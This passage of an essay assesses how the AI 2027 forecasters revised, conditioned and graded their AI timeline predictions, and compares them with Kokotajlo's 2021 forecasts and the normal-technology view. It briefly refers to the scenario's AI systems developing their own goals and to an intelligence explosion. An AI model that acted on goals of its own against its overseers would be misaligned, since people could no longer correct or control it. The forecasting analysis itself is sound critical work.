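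Changing a forecast moves the target only if readers can no longer hold the old forecast against the forecaster. Lifland and colleagues make it easy for readers to hold theirs against them, because they give the old forecast, the new one and the main reason for the change, METR's assessment of Anthropic. From that assessment, they calculate that AI is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. They also admit that even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

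The direction of the changes matters too. A forecaster who expects to move the date later at the next revision should move it now, so honest revisions should go both ways over time. A date that always stayed five years away would be a bad sign. Kokotajlo's median was about three years away in April 2025 and more than four years away that November, but the team has since moved its dates much closer.

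It also has to be clear who made each forecast. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead corrected news articles about their revisions. Journalists had attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, partly because the team's website showed Lifland's forecast first.

The November revision has a weakness of its own. The model had given METR's findings less than a 4% chance, so it may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. One of their new estimates still uses the old model, keeping only the simulated futures that match METR's findings, and gives a median of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. That estimate relies on a small, unusual part of a model that had just failed. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

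In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He says many recent revisions look like people "fixing their failure to update previously". If so, the forecasters changed their dates honestly but late.

### "As fast as is technically feasible"

In August 2026 the forecasters changed an assumption behind their forecasts, which is less visible than changing a date. Their supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of the authors had been assuming no such slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports their decision that all their forecasts would describe what happens if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

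This narrows the claim, as people do when they move a target. The forecasters announced the change before they knew the outcome, and they had a reasonable motive, because predicting what AI can do is a different task from predicting what governments will do. But they are also urging companies to pause, and if companies did, the forecast for 2027 would no longer apply.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a similar problem, because they advise people to keep control of AI and also predict that people will. The forecasters handle it better, because they separate their prediction from their advice by making the prediction explicitly conditional on there being no "substantial" slowdown. If there is no such slowdown and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, they will have been wrong. They should still define "substantial" now. A law that halted large training runs would clearly count and an electricity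 shortage clearly wouldn't, but it is harder to say whether a company delaying one model by two months for safety tests would.

### A scenario is not a median

Many readers took the year in the title as the date the forecasters expected. In Filan's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview recorded some months before its August 2026 release, Lifland explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in 2024. That median had moved later by the time they published, but redating the whole story would have taken a lot of work, and they all still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

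The most likely year can be well before the median. Suppose someone gives strong AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of strong AGI by the end of that year is only 25%, and the median is 2029.

Lifland also said the scenario is so detailed because a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to argue with, even though vague statements are more likely to be true. With so many details, the story is almost certainly wrong somewhere. If it had only ten, each 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of getting them all right would be about 11%. Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI systems develop in the story.

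Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't solve this. Lifland supposed that each month had a 3% chance of something extremely strange happening. A writer who always chose the most likely outcome would never include such an event, even though the chance of at least one within two years would be about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴). He thinks *AI 2027* probably contains too few strange events.

All this is sensible, but it gives the authors two ways to look right. They can point to the scenario if 2027 is dramatic and to their later medians if it is uneventful. On 22 November 2025 they added a note to the scenario's website saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". By then the scenario, which has 2027 in its title and "predictive accuracy" as its stated goal, had been public for more than seven months.

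It is fairest to judge the forecasters' dates by their published probabilities and their scenario by whether events are following the same path. They recommend something similar themselves, which is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether reality is roughly on track, and then adjust the dates to match the actual pace. But almost any delay can be described as "on track but slower." At 30% of the predicted pace, the intelligence explosion would start in early 2031 instead of at the beginning of 2027, and someone could still call that a slow version of *AI 2027*. The method needs a minimum pace, below which the scenario counts as having failed.

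### How *AI 2027* has scored so far

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an early outside assessment, found that events were about a month behind the scenario by the end of September 2025. Its author pointed out that the predictions it checked were the easiest to verify.

The forecasters graded themselves in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff the scenario puts in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

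The result depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. To their credit, they used this method even though averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%, and the median was 84%.

The single score also obscures large differences between predictions in the AI Futures Project's grading. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-Bench Verified, the forecasters expected a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate the lead at zero to two months. One grade depended on which version of the forecast they used, and they reported both results. The length of the coding tasks AI could do was growing at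 1.04 times the pace their model had predicted, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally shared, which contained an error.

Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July 2026, and the newest full grading, from August, put it at 70% to 90%. This doesn't mean that progress sped up by that much, because they had also dropped some old predictions, as they explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, one of which they had missed badly, but also predictions about computing power, where they had mostly done well, so the effect on the score is hard to judge.

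The worst misses in August were political and social. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China's government has brought its AI projects together and made computing power a priority, but the forecasters saw no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier. That may be true, but changing the measure after a bad result would start to move the target, so they were right to leave the miss in the grading.

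### The 17% figure

The lowest score in February was for how much AI speeds up AI research. That speedup matters most because the second half of the scenario depends on it. Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, highlighted the forecasters' own estimate of 17%.

Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the figure is easy to misread. They had compared their latest estimate of the speed-up with their original estimate for April 2025, which they now think was too high. The AI Futures Project explains that it made that estimate before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools than without them.

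An example with made-up numbers shows the effect. Suppose the forecasters thought in April 2025 that AI was speeding research up by 20%, and expected this to reach 50% by the end of the year. If the speedup reached 25%, it would seem to have risen by 5 points instead of 30, or 17% of the predicted rise. But if the true figure in April was only 5%, the speedup rose by 20 points, or two thirds of the predicted rise.

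So 17% understates how fast the speed-up was growing. The starting point was part of the forecast too, though, and it was wrong.

By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to progress had gone from far behind the scenario to five months ahead of it. A rough check supports them. If better methods and more computing power used to contribute equally, as in Cotra's simple model, then overall progress at 1.7 times its former pace means that methods are improving 2.4 times as fast (1 + 2.4 = 2 × 1.7). *AI 2027* has them improving 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. But the February score came from the forecasters' own guesses, and the November score came from METR's assessment, much of which Anthropic redacted. A measure that can change this much in nine months is still too uncertain to settle much by itself.

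### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo has the longest track record in this dispute. He wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) went through its predictions with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

He was very accurate about the technology. He expected text predictors to become chatbots, then chatbots to write "notes to self" before answering (researchers now call this chain of thought), and later groups of AI agents to check one another's work. He was roughly right about when each would happen. He also foresaw that AI revenue in 2023 would cover training costs of over $100 million, and that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant.

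Some technical details were wrong. He thought companies would produce agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse.

His biggest miss was his social prediction that a flood of AI propaganda and censorship would leave Western liberals and conservatives using entirely separate technology by 2026. He told Collier that he "basically missed this", but also said that AI propaganda might be having exactly the effect he had predicted without anyone noticing. His admission is worth more than that defense, which anyone could use to save any prediction about hidden influence.

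He did not generally overestimate how fast AI would spread. His forecast that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low, and he expected no effect on economic growth.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that someone who missed the publication date could take Kokotajlo's 2021 essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, but Narayanan and Kapoor also praise the essay's technical predictions. However, many people made predictions in 2021, and people still discuss only the ones that came true. Kokotajlo says his record should count for something but not too much. *AI 2027* covers fewer years than the 2021 essay, but he thinks it covers more technological revolutions.

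The forecasters' record is a good reason to take their predictions about AI capabilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust the later chapters of *AI 2027*, which depend on how governments behave. In the story, China steals an AI model, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. The forecasters' wrong predictions about China and public attention suggest that they still predict politics less well than AI capabilities.

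The misses fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that social effects are harder to predict. But that view also gives them reason to be less confident in their own prediction that AI will take decades to transform society, which is about social effects.

### Is the explosion always still to come?

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is "really two stories": things continue fairly normally until early 2027, and then AI suddenly takes over most white-collar work. The reader argued that being right about the normal part doesn't show that the leap will follow. AI helps with individual tasks but is still far from replacing whole workers, and the scenario treats self-improvement as a switch that somehow solves this.

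This is a good objection to relying on the gradings, because both camps expected similar developments up to 2027. Another forecast has the same problem. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, also formerly of OpenAI, predicted AGI by 2027 in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In mid-2026, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* marked that prediction "Open" and the intelligence explosion of 2027 to 2029 "Pending". But it already marked a prediction about America's lasting technical lead "Wrong".

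The newsletter's author had written that the two views do not diverge until strong AGI. Lifland replied that he expected a lot of evidence before then, but worried that people wouldn't change their minds because there might be no single conclusive piece of evidence. The author agreed that the original wording was an overstatement.

METR's assessment is the kind of evidence Lifland meant. Both camps said in their joint statement that before strong AGI, AI would accelerate research, "but not dramatically so", though neither said how much acceleration would be dramatic. Improving models twice as fast looks fairly dramatic. If it is, either that shared expectation was wrong or strong AGI is close, and the forecasters have now chosen the second explanation.

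The sceptic's charge is stronger against claims without a date. Nobody can refute the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen someday, because it could always happen later. Part of Lifland's reasoning is close to such a claim. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before AI fails at it more than half the time. Lifland expects this length to double faster and faster. He argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, so the measure must become infinite, which it never would by doubling at a steady rate.

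He told Filan that his belief in this eventual speed-up is "not really sensitive to the past data". He gave it a 45% chance in the team's original model and about 90% in the newer one. The argument assumes that AI will surpass people at essentially everything, which is much of what Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, so a forecast based on it can't be evidence against their view. The forecasters now rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers, partly because people disagree strongly about this curve.

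Dates make the claim testable only if the range is narrow enough. In the interview, Lifland gave a 20% chance of an automated coder by about the end of 2027 and 75% by the late 2030s or 2040. If there were still no automated coder in 2040, that wouldn't refute his forecast, because he gave that outcome a 25% chance.

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be testable sooner. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restates the prediction precisely enough to test and argues that it will probably turn out to be false. Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft, but the prediction is Anthropic's, so its failure would count more against Anthropic than against them.

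Their own November forecasts are the better test. Suppose a defender of the normal-technology thesis gives a 1% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If that happens, the result favors the forecasters by at least 35 to 1. If it doesn't, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the result favors the thesis by about 1.5 to 1 over a forecaster who said 35% (0.99 ÷ 0.65), and by about 2.8 to 1 over one who said 65% (0.99 ÷ 0.35).

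An uneventful 2027 would therefore not refute the forecasters, and they could reasonably choose a later date. But the miss would still count against them. If a forecaster gave an event a 65% chance and was wrong, then gave it 65% again before 2030 and was wrong again, while a defender of the thesis said 1% both times, the two misses together would favor the thesis by about 8 to 1.
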